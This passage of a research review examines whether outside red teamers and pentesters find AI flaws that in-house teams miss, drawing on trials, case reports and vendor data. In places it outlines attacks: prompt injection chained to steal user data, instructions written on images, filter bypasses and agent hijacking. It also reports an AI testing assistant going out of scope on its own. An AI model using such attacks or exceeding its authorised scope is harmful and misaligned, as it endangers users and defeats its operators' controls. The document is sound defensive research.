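AI-assisted testers made 505 attempts on targets outside the scope, most of them by four people, compared with 8 by the unassisted group. Sometimes the AI went out of scope by itself, and in one case a tester approved a forbidden target that it had suggested. Yu and colleagues recommend technical barriers, such as restricting which addresses the testing machine can reach, because instructions and human supervision were not enough.

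Assistance also made more work for the experts who checked the findings. They had nearly three times as many claims to read from the assisted testers as from the unassisted group, and they rejected 25.5% of the assisted testers' claims, compared with about 19% of the unassisted group's. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how the volunteer project behind cURL, a widely used networking tool, stopped paying bug bounties in early 2026 after AI-generated reports overwhelmed it.

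Automation has probably advanced beyond what these trials measured. Yu and colleagues' assistant ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was not among the strongest models available. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could find 265 known flaws in changes to real software such as Firefox. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, missed, and missed four that the older model found. Mozilla identified 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026 while using Claude Mythos Preview, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

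Software can already do much of what an ordinary second tester would, especially when checking a network or code for many possible weaknesses. In each comparison with professionals, people still added something, mainly by choosing a better route and noticing what the software had missed, though stronger models may have since reduced that contribution. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on simulated networks and found that GPT-5.5 could carry out complex intrusions but did not completely take over one of the networks. Agents also did better when hints narrowed the search, so a good threat model may make an automated tester more effective.

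### Domain experts and generalists

Less direct evidence exists on whether a specialist such as a biologist would find more dangerous behaviour in a model than a skilled generalist, partly because the two seldom work together. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people about red teaming language models. Some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

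The case for experts is stronger for judging results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings for the same dangerous content could differ by 100 points depending on its wording. The paper argues that raters without technical knowledge may react to alarming words because they can't tell how much the content would help an attacker. Such raters could miss a dangerous answer written in dull language and report a harmless one that sounds frightening.

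Automating the attacks does not remove this problem. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a model that can write attacks for goals it was not trained on. Its developers used automatic detectors to judge whether the attacks succeeded, and they acknowledge that someone with specialised expertise would have to determine whether the outputs were really harmful.

Testers can also contribute knowledge unrelated to any profession, such as a language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, points out that several standard collections of test prompts are entirely in English. Running those prompts more often would not reveal a weakness that appears only in Yoruba. A deployer with customers in Lagos might therefore learn more by adding one tester who speaks Yoruba than by adding a hundred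 who don't speak it.

### Estimating the flaws that both teams missed

Two teams that work separately can also help a company estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose its own team finds 20 flaws in the e-mail assistant, an outside team finds 15, and 10 flaws appear on both lists. The company knows of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 flaws.

The outsiders found 10 of the in-house team's 20 flaws, or half. If they also found half of all the flaws in the system, their 15 findings are half of the total, which must be 30. In general, where the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws and share m, the estimate is:

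Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

That leaves five flaws that neither team has found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's use in software inspection back to 1992.

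The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It would have been 25 if the teams had shared 12 flaws, and about 38 if they had shared 8.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the assistant has 50 flaws, but both teams use the same scanning tools and learned about AI attacks from the same list, so they can find only 30 of them. Each team finds some of those 30, and they happen to find 10 of the same ones. The formula correctly estimates that their methods can reveal 30 flaws, but it leaves out the other 20. The company would believe it had missed 5 flaws when it had missed 25.

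The estimate falls further if both teams start with the most obvious attacks, because they will find more of the same flaws than chance would predict. With 13 shared flaws, the estimate is 23, only one more than the 22 the teams would have found. The company might conclude that it had found nearly every flaw, even though the overlap came from both teams trying the same attacks.

The code review results from Yang and colleagues can be used to check the formula against a known total of 265 flaws. GPT-6 sol found 202 of them and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, including 144 that both models found.

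| Pair of testers | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both | Known in total | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house and outside teams (invented example) | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 30 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 202 | 148 | 144 | 206 | 208 | 265 |
| Yu and colleagues' testers with and without AI | 104 | 62 | 46 | 120 | 140 | At least 128 |

For the two GPT models, the formula estimates that about 2 flaws remain, but the real number is 59. Using more models helped, but all eight together still missed 23 flaws. Independent reviewers with the same individual success rates would very probably have found every flaw. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the missed flaws were harder to find, the models shared gaps in their training, or the grading was too strict.

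In the penetration testing trial, the AI working alone found eight flaws that both groups of testers had missed, so the true total is at least 128. That is consistent with the estimate of 140 but does not confirm it.

The estimate can also be too high. If the teams describe one flaw in different words and the company counts it twice, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total grows. False findings have the same effect, because the other team is unlikely to report them. Dividing the work also inflates the estimate. If a company tells the outsiders to skip whatever its own staff have covered, the test may be worthwhile, but the company can't use the overlap to estimate how many flaws remain.

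More elaborate versions of the method allow for some of these problems. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models in which some flaws are easier to find than others and some testers are better at finding them. But these models need more than two lists, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. A company could get four lists from two teams of two by asking each tester to record findings separately before comparing notes. It should also ask the outside team which tools it plans to use, since a team that relies on the same tools as the company's own testers will probably find less that is new and make the system look more thoroughly tested than it is.

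## Case reports from developers, deployers and public institutes

The experiments in the previous section gave many testers the same target, whereas a company that buys an assessment has one system and one contract, and usually keeps the report private. Evidence about real engagements therefore comes from the accounts people choose to publish. Three things matter in each account: what the testers found, what the organisation changed, and whether its own staff would have found the same flaws. Hardly any account establishes the third, and the best available clue is whether the organisation's own tests had already missed the flaw.

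### A specialist team inside Microsoft

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

The team starts from the harm a system could do and works backwards to the people who might cause it and the weaknesses that would let them. Those people need not be attackers. In one set of tests, the red teamers played users in distress, including one who had lost a relative and one who talked of self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond.

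Some operations combined several weaknesses. In one, the testers found out which internal functions an application could call by prompting it in a language with little training data. They then used a prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions and extracted users' private data. A test of the model alone would have missed this, because the damage depended on what the application could run.

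Other flaws had little to do with AI. A video-processing product contained an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video library, and an attacker could have uploaded a malicious file to reach the company's internal systems. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Many ordinary penetration testers could have found this flaw, so a company that hires AI specialists should check that they can also do conventional security work.

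Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematical ones that require access to a model's internals. For example, a model that usually refused typed illegal requests often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. Testers at deployers that rent their models can therefore still find many weaknesses without that access.

Microsoft's red team only finds problems and the product teams fix them, so the red team works as an outside assessor within the same company. This arrangement suggests that a large company can get much of the skill it needs without hiring an external provider. But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many flaws the red team found, or how many of those the product teams had missed or went on to fix. Of their five case studies, only the one about FFmpeg describes a repair.

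### The skills that large developers still seek outside

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft say that a language model can recognise hate speech or explicit content reasonably well, but that they needed subject experts to assess some answers in specialised fields. They say automatic judges are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were also working with other Microsoft researchers and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for the tests with distressed users.

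Language coverage is another gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' safety training was only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages have plenty of written text for a model to learn from, and the team left open whether the result would hold for languages with less.

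In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced an External Red Team Alliance to fill some of these gaps. One part funds 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. The other is a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's own tests when they require knowledge of a particular language, culture, technical field or type of attack. Microsoft now says that outside expertise is "in many cases" essential to red teaming.

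The gifts are small for a company of Microsoft's size. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026). If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000. The announcement contains no test results, so it is evidence of what Microsoft thinks it lacks, but not yet of what outsiders have contributed.

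OpenAI has published more about results. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using outsiders: to discover new risks, test existing defences, add specialist knowledge, and reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Its examples include several changes to products.

- Before OpenAI released an early version of its image generator DALL-E, testers found that "visual synonyms" got around its ban on sexual images. These are descriptions of one thing that produce a picture resembling another. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.
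- Tests of GPT-4o's speech feature revealed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI added defences and a test that detects when the voice departs from the one it is supposed to use.
- Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used their prompts as models for a much larger set of automatic tests.

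The third example shows how a company can still get some benefit from an engagement after the testers leave. Its engineers can run the testers' attacks against every new version, including attacks they could not have thought of themselves.

It's unclear how many of these problems OpenAI's own staff would have found. The voice imitation was unintentional, so anyone who talked to the model for long enough might have heard it. The biological work is a better case for using outsiders, because scientists assessed how well the o1 models could write experimental protocols, which a security engineer could hardly do. Ahmad and colleagues expect this need to grow, because judging a more capable model's answers takes more knowledge. But they say that OpenAI's internal teams generally choose the first areas to test, since they know most about how a model was made and how it did in earlier tests. The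 outside experts then narrow or widen that list.

Using outsiders also has drawbacks. Ahmad and colleagues mention the expense, the risk that a new attack method leaks, and the advantage testers may gain in their own research or business by seeing a model early.

### Tests by the US and British governments

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of tests by two public bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute.

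According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for a user. An attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and pose as the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's engineers first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

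This case is some of the best evidence that outsiders can add to a strong in-house team. CAISI attacked the product after its release, so the flaws had already got past OpenAI's own checks. OpenAI's engineers might have found them later, but an attacker might have found them first. The case also shows why testers should pursue flaws that look harmless. If CAISI's engineers had not done so, they would have reported only two minor bugs.

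The British institute concentrated on the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Both institutes also attacked the filters Anthropic uses to block dangerous conversations with Claude, and found that hidden instructions and disguised text could get past early versions. One method worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. Anthropic did not say how long the redesign took.

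Both companies gave the institutes access that ordinary customers don't have, such as versions of models without some of their safeguards. A commercial tester working for a deployer would rarely get such access. The companies under test also provided these accounts and chose what to disclose.

The institutes have since extended this work to other developers. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes agreements with both governments but reports no findings. The agreements include joint work with the US centre on shared datasets and repeatable methods for adversarial tests.

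### The Singapore pilot

Most organisations that use AI are deployers, and the fullest set of cases about them comes from Singapore. In February 2025, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began pairing deployers with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 deployers and 16 testing firms from nine countries and territories. The applications included a tool that screens job candidates, an assistant that drafts e-mails to a bank's wealthy clients, and a chatbot that answers questions about road safety. Sixteen of the applications were already in use, seven of them only by a limited group.

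In the pilot, the testers had to come from outside the organisation and examine the whole application, not just the model. The organisers didn't ask to see the results, so the pilot is much more informative about how outsiders test an AI system than about what they find.

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most, then selected some of them for testing. The most common was inaccurate or incomplete answers, tested in 15 applications. Nine applications were tested for breaches of rules specific to their use, such as financial regulations, and nine for harmful content. Only three were tested for security as a separate risk, and three for disclosure of confidential data. The pilot therefore provides evidence mainly about reliability, although some testers used adversarial methods to look for harmful content.

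The participants narrowed the risks in two ways. Standard Chartered, a bank, and its tester PwC began with a comprehensive list and rated how relevant each risk was. Changi Airport Group, which runs Singapore's main airport, began by asking what could hurt its users or its reputation. The first approach gives a company a record to show its regulator. The second is often faster, but someone may later have to justify what it left out. Both are similar to answering the second question of threat modelling, "What can go wrong?", and many deployers found this work harder than running the tests.

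They then had to turn each risk into something that testers could measure.

| Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mind Interview's screening of job candidates | Unfair bias | Ratios comparing outcomes by sex, by race, and by both together |
| Standard Chartered's e-mail drafts | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Rate of invented or contradictory statements; similarity of drafts made from the same input |
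| Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccurate reports | Whether amounts, dates, names and critical instructions are present and correct |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Needless refusals | Share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered |

Measures with the same familiar name can test different things. Suppose an airport's website says that a lounge closes at midnight, and a chatbot tells a traveller that it closes at midnight and has showers. The answer fails one common measure of "faithfulness", which requires the source to support every statement, because the website does not mention showers. It passes another, which requires only that the source not contradict any statement. A deployer that receives a faithfulness score of 98% needs to know which measure the tester used.

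### Why the testers rarely used standard benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers or scoring rules. Testers used benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, mostly to check for general problems such as toxic content or insecure code. A public benchmark can't contain the correct answers to questions about one company's internal documents, or measure whether a hospital's software has followed a particular medical guideline.

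The testers therefore had to make or find most of their own test data, which participants in 13 of the 17 cases called a challenge. Some used historical records, others wrote realistic questions with the help of a language model or simulated unusual users, and in seven cases they red-teamed the application. The foundation writes that data specific to the application was the most common choice, with nine cases, but its chart shows ten for simulation.

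Most tests had only a few hundred cases because participants spent so much of their time deciding what to test. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks.

Even specialists can underestimate how many prompts they need to catch a rare failure. A co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes in a guest article in the foundation's report that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. But 10,000 independent prompts have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,100 prompts.

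### What the human experts did

Language models judged the answers in 13 or 14 of the applications, and people reviewed answers in about as many (AI Verify Foundation's text and table swap the two figures). People were needed partly to check the automatic judges, but their work began much earlier. Subject experts helped to choose the risks, define a good answer, label the test data and interpret the results. Participants knew in theory that they should involve these experts early, but the foundation found they underestimated how much of the experts' time this would take.

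Fourtitude, which sells a customer service chatbot called Assure.ai, worried that a model trained abroad would offend religious or racial sensitivities in Malaysia. Neither Fourtitude nor its tester, AIDX, could easily have made a test for this alone. AIDX had ten attack methods but struggled to find the relevant local knowledge, much of which came from Fourtitude. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025), Fourtitude supplied 68 starting prompts on 34 sensitive topics, and AIDX applied each method to each prompt to produce 680 attacks.

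The results were still hard to interpret. Whether some answers were acceptable depended on local custom and law, and a refusal could count as a successful defence or as poor service. The attack success rate also needed a baseline, so AIDX ran the same attacks on the underlying model. The published figures are disguised, so readers cannot judge how much Fourtitude's safeguards helped.

Testers also benefited from knowing how an application worked internally. CheckMate is a service that tells people whether a message is a scam, and its developers feared that criminals would trick it into calling their scams genuine. Its tester, Advai, learned how the service passed information from one step to the next and used this knowledge to refine its attacks.

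### Changi Airport's chatbot

AskMax answers travellers' questions about matters such as check-in, shops and transport. It filters each question, looks up information in the airport's database, writes a reply with a language model and checks the reply before sending it. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how the airport worked with two outside firms.

The first firm, PRISM Eval, tried to make the chatbot produce harmful answers. Its software wrote hostile prompts and adjusted each new one based on the chatbot's last reply. It sent about 27,000 prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and disinformation. Another language model scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information). A score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

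PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps its software needed to get a harmful answer. This is a sensible measure, since a chatbot that produces one after two steps is easier to abuse than one that takes 50. But there is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough for a public chatbot, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with ordinary language models, which don't have the chatbot's filters or database. PRISM Eval's tool was largely designed for testing models, and the account recommends adding more kinds of prompt injection for testing complete applications.

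The second firm, Guardrails AI, simulated ordinary travellers. It generated about 100 conversations on each topic and used three automatic judges to check for invented facts, offensive language and needless refusals. The judge for invented facts split each reply into claims and looked each one up in the airport's database. The firm adjusted the judges three or four times to match what the airport wanted, then had people check a sample of the results.

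The outside testers affected the airport's priorities in only one of the two tests. PRISM Eval's work confirmed that the six categories chosen at the start were reasonable. Guardrails AI's simulated conversations revealed recurring patterns that led the team to change its priorities halfway through, but the account doesn't say what those patterns were.

PRISM Eval's part took about 50 hours of the airport's time, 50 hours of the tester's and a week of work by the chatbot's developer, or roughly 140 hours altogether. The number of prompts, 27,000, is a poor argument for hiring a firm, because the airport's staff could have run a free attack tool instead of typing prompts by hand. A stronger argument is that PRISM Eval already had a tested set of attacks and a way to score the replies. The plan was to measure the chatbot, improve it and measure it again, but the account gives neither result.

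### Changi General Hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital had an application that read reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracted eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommended when the patient should return for another examination. The hospital had tried a popular open-source measure of summary quality, but wasn't sure that the scores matched a doctor's judgement. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains how SoftServe, a technology consultancy, helped the hospital develop a better test.

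A general quality score can give every fact equal weight. A summary that gets seven facts right but the number of polyps wrong might score well, even though that error could change the patient's treatment. SoftServe therefore tested the steps separately, using about 100 old reports from which the hospital had removed patients' identities.

1. The hospital's experts recorded the correct facts and recommendation for each report.
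2. SoftServe compared the facts extracted by the application with the experts' facts.
3. It compared the application's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
4. It wrote the medical guideline as a set of rules in a program, and used them to check whether the application's recommendation followed from the facts that it had extracted.

The separate tests showed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when a guideline has several grounds for the same advice. For example, a patient may need an early follow-up because of one large polyp, so miscounting the small ones makes no difference. For a patient with only small polyps, the same mistake could lead to the wrong advice. A test of the final recommendation alone would have missed the mistake in the first case.

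The outsiders' work also needed correction. SoftServe's program left out some unusual cases in the guideline, and according to the account, this is why a medical expert has to stay involved. But the experts were busy, and the hospital struggled to get their help each time it wanted to test a small improvement.

The work took about 30 hours, which seems like little time for what the hospital learned. The application's actual error rates are confidential. Even if it had made no mistakes on 100 reports, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 3%. The account includes several suggested improvements, such as showing the sentence each fact came from, but not whether the hospital made them.

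This case is fairly persuasive evidence that an outsider helped, because the hospital had tried to evaluate the application by itself and doubted the result. SoftServe contributed a way of testing, but the hospital's own doctors had the medical knowledge to judge what a good answer was. The test didn't involve an attacker, so it provides little evidence about security.

### Later tests in Singapore

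The pilot became a permanent programme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, including the original 17, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The newer ones include a legal research tool, accounting software with autonomous agents and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

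At least three of the original deployers returned for a second test: Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) shows that each worked with a different testing firm the second time. Their return suggests they found the first test worthwhile, though the programme's introductions, publicity and possible funding may also have drawn them back.

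The most informative of the newer cases concerns KBTG, the technology arm of the Thai bank KASIKORNBANK. Its internal chatbot, Jingjai, answers employees' questions about insurance and other benefits, and is supposed to give facts without advice. Unlike most earlier accounts, the AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports findings.

The tester, Vulcan, produced 1,276 test cases by combining 11 threats, 29 attack methods and four ways of writing: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. Vulcan repeated the same attacks in separate sessions to catch intermittent failures, and hired native speakers to write the Romanised Thai as employees might type it.

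In one test, the chatbot named shares to buy on the Thai stock exchange, which a regulator could regard as investment advice. In another, it began to describe how it retrieved information and which tools it used, details that could help an attacker plan the next step. The chatbot handled widely known political topics well, including criticism of the monarchy and the border dispute with Cambodia, but showed prejudice against people from rural areas.

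Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English. The account gives no percentages, and each form of writing had only 319 test cases. If about a tenth of the attacks succeeded, a difference of nearly five percentage points could be due to chance. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but Vulcan concluded that the chatbot had failed to understand many of them. Romanised Thai was also the form in which the chatbot started to reveal its internal workings, although a tester who looked only at the success rate would have called it the safest.

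According to a Singaporean official in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), KBTG's team had expected a routine check of a simple tool. This suggests that, on its own, the team would not have looked for investment advice in a chatbot about employee benefits, at least not soon. But KBTG's employees speak Thai and know the bank's regulations, so they could probably have found the problem if told to look for it. Two of them spent about four weeks on the project. KBTG accepted that the chatbot's behaviour varied between languages, but the article doesn't mention any repairs.

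The same article describes a January 2026 red-teaming exercise with experts from 14 countries in Asia and the Pacific. A chatbot refused to give hints about a secret password in English but revealed it in Khmer. The Khmer prompt was worded quite differently, though, and sounded like a request for a language lesson, so the language itself may not have caused the failure. Across the whole exercise, the organisers did find weaker protection in regional languages.

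In some later tests, it was also hard to define a correct answer. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, an account of its testing of a legal research tool, notes that small changes to a legal question can change the right answer. The testers had to check whether each answer was correct and complete, and whether its citations supported it.

The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that, after the pilot, participants asked for cheaper tools, accreditation for testers, and common standards so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. The foundation announced an accreditation scheme in May 2026, with launch planned for the third quarter of the year, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Accreditation may exclude weak firms, but it won't show whether two good ones would reach the same result.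 Having both test the same application could show that.

### Early tests of an assurance framework

The Singapore tests deliberately left out an organisation's procedures, but Kim and colleagues' assurance framework, published in January 2026, covers them. Trials of the framework on the document-tagging and housing tools found problems specific to each system, and the experts who reviewed the framework considered it broadly sound and usable.

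This is encouraging for a prototype, because a fixed questionnaire could easily have given both organisations the same general advice. But the prototype's designers ran the trials themselves and did not compare it with an ordinary audit or a review by the organisations' own staff.

### The limits of case reports

People choose which cases to publish, and they are unlikely to choose an engagement that found nothing or ended in a billing dispute. Bullwinkel and colleagues present five examples from more than 80 operations, probably chosen because they are instructive. The deployers in Singapore volunteered, so they may have been more careful than average, or more willing to admit that they needed help.

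Most of the authors also had something to gain. Microsoft and OpenAI want customers to trust their products, and testing firms want new clients. The AI Verify Foundation wanted to support a market for assurance as well as study it, and its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) openly tells testers that they can use the programme to meet potential customers. It also says that test results will stay confidential, which probably persuaded more companies to take part but denied outsiders the information they would need to judge the tests.

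| Case | Findings published | Success or error rate | Repair reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's red team | Five examples | None overall | In one example |
| OpenAI's external testers | Selected examples | None | Yes, in several examples |
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | Two flaws | About 50% for the combined attack | Yes, within one business day |
| Changi Airport | None in detail | None | Planned, with no result |
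| Changi General Hospital | General lessons | None | Suggestions only |
| Fourtitude | General lessons | Disguised | None |
| KBTG | Several examples | None | None |

The most serious gap is that none of these organisations asked its own staff, for comparison, to spend the same number of hours on the same system. Doing so would take fairly little effort. Before the outsiders start, the in-house team could list every flaw it knows about or suspects and give the list to someone who isn't involved in the test. Afterwards, the organisation could compare that list with the outsiders' findings to see which were new and to estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

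### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and reviewed the research literature. They found little agreement on the purpose of red teaming, what testers should examine, who should do it and with what resources, or what should happen afterwards. They accepted that companies may use it effectively in private, but said that presenting it as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a visible precaution that reassures people without doing much to protect them.

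The cases above support part of this criticism. The Singapore accounts clearly describe the purpose of each test, the system, the testers and the hours, but mostly omit what the deployer decided as a result. A company could take part, ignore every finding and still appear in a published case study. However, CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is hard to dismiss as theatre because it led to a specific repair.

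Ahmad and colleagues cite the criticism and agree that red teaming is not a complete solution. They note that results can go out of date as soon as a model changes, and recommend turning findings into tests the developer can repeat. They also call for outside parties to set thresholds and for a way to hold companies accountable for the risks testers discover. Their paper does not include such thresholds, so OpenAI still decided for itself which findings were serious enough to act on.

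Bullwinkel and colleagues defend red teaming more modestly. They argue that nobody can make an AI system completely secure, but that repeated rounds of attack and repair are useful because they increase the effort needed to break it, ideally beyond what an attacker would gain. A company could measure progress toward that goal. PRISM Eval's average number of steps to a harmful answer is a rough measure of this effort, and publishing the figure for AskMax before and after its repairs would have shown whether the effort increased.

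## Field records of flaws, repairs and breaches

Outside testing improves security when testers find flaws and the client fixes them, so that fewer attacks succeed. Testing companies have good records of the flaws they find and fair records of the fixes. Clients pay for testing to reduce successful attacks, but hardly anyone has data on that reduction.

### Flaws that testers find in AI systems

The largest public record belongs to Cobalt, a penetration testing company. For its 2026 report, Cobalt gave the Cyentia Institute, a security data research firm, the results of more than 16,500 tests from the past five years. The tests came from nearly 3,000 organisations, or more than 2,700 according to Cobalt's press release. Testers rated 32% of findings on AI applications as high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests.

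These percentages measure the share of findings that are high-risk, not the number of serious flaws in a system. Suppose a website test and a chatbot test each find three high-risk flaws, out of 25 findings for the website and ten for the chatbot. The high-risk share is 12% for the website and 30% for the chatbot. Cobalt's headline figures leave out the number of findings per test.

CyberCX (2026), an Australian security company, avoids this problem by counting tests. It found at least one severe flaw in half of its 2025 penetration tests of AI applications, almost double the rate for web applications. AI applications therefore seem to have serious flaws more often, at least among organisations that pay for testing.

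In *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that the testing company BreachLock found weaknesses from the OWASP list in every AI application it tested. This third record is less informative than the first two because the list includes misinformation, so a chatbot that sometimes invents a fact could qualify. BreachLock found prompt injection, a more specific problem, in 28% of the applications.

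Cobalt also has figures on which flaws testers report. The 2024 column below comes from Cobalt's earlier report on language models, and the other two come from its 2026 report, *The AI Pentesting Pulse*.

| Type of flaw | Share of AI findings, 2024 | Share of AI findings, 2026 report | Share of that type rated severe, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Improper handling of a model's output | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
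| Disclosure of sensitive information | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive agency | Not listed | 4% | 37.5% |
| SQL injection (typed text that runs as a database command) | 19.4% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Stored cross-site scripting (hostile code saved in a web page) | 9.7% | Not listed | Not listed |

Prompt injection rose from third place to first, perhaps because testers met more vulnerable applications or became better at looking for the flaw. The figures also depend on how testers label what they find. A tester who gets an e-mail assistant to forward bank details could record the flaw as prompt injection or as excessive agency. The low figure for excessive agency therefore doesn't mean that few assistants have too many permissions.

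The AI part of Cobalt's record may be small. If the 2026 percentages all describe one set of findings, the smallest set that could produce them all has 402 findings. The same arithmetic gives 165 for 2024. The true totals could be multiples of these, but a reader shouldn't assume that each figure about AI is based on 16,500 tests.

The records show that paid testers find serious flaws in AI systems, but none of the three companies reports how many of these flaws its clients' own staff already knew about, so it is unclear how many the clients needed an outsider to find.

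### Flaws that clients fix

Cobalt's customers fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws that testers found in their AI applications, the lowest rate for any type of test. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77%. A year earlier, Cobalt had reported a rate of 21% for AI.

Two changes in the measure explain little of this large jump. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) used ten years of tests and counted "serious" findings, while the 2026 report used five years and counted "high-risk" ones. Both terms cover the top two severity ratings, and both periods include nearly all of Cobalt's AI tests because it only began testing language models in 2022. A looser definition of "fixed" would probably have raised the other rates too, but the rate for APIs hardly moved. It was already above 75% in 2025, according to SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities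 fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025).

Cobalt's customers therefore probably fixed a larger share of their serious AI flaws. How much they have improved is harder to judge, because the 2026 figure includes older findings. If half of the findings in the 2026 record were new, and customers fixed no more of the old ones than the 21% they had already fixed, they would have had to fix 55% of the new ones to bring the total to 38%. If they went back and repaired old flaws instead, they may be handling new ones no better than before.

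Cobalt's 2025 and 2026 figures for all types of test are not comparable. In 2025, it reported that customers had fixed 69% of all serious findings. In 2026, it reported that "the typical organization" fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. The first figure pools all the findings, so a few companies with large backlogs can lower it. The second appears to describe an organisation in the middle of the range, so those companies would hardly affect it. For the same reason, it is fairer to compare the 38% for AI with the 77% for APIs than with the 86%.

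The usual time to repair an AI flaw also rose, from 19 days to 36. Joe Brinkley, who leads security research at Cobalt, argues that this is good news because customers used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on the hard ones. He could well be right, since the measure covers only flaws that were fixed. For example, a company that fixes one flaw in a day and never fixes nine others has an average repair time of one day.

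Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) calls the half-life the best single measure because it reflects both speed and completeness. The half-life is the number of days until a customer has fixed half of its findings, counting those still open in the total. Customers have fixed fewer than half of their high-risk AI findings, so as a group these findings have not reached their half-life.

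### Whether the supplier's model is to blame

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low rate mostly to flaws in the models, which customers often cannot repair. A deployer that rents a model can't retrain it to resist a particular injection, so this must be part of the explanation. However, some of Cobalt's evidence suggests other causes.

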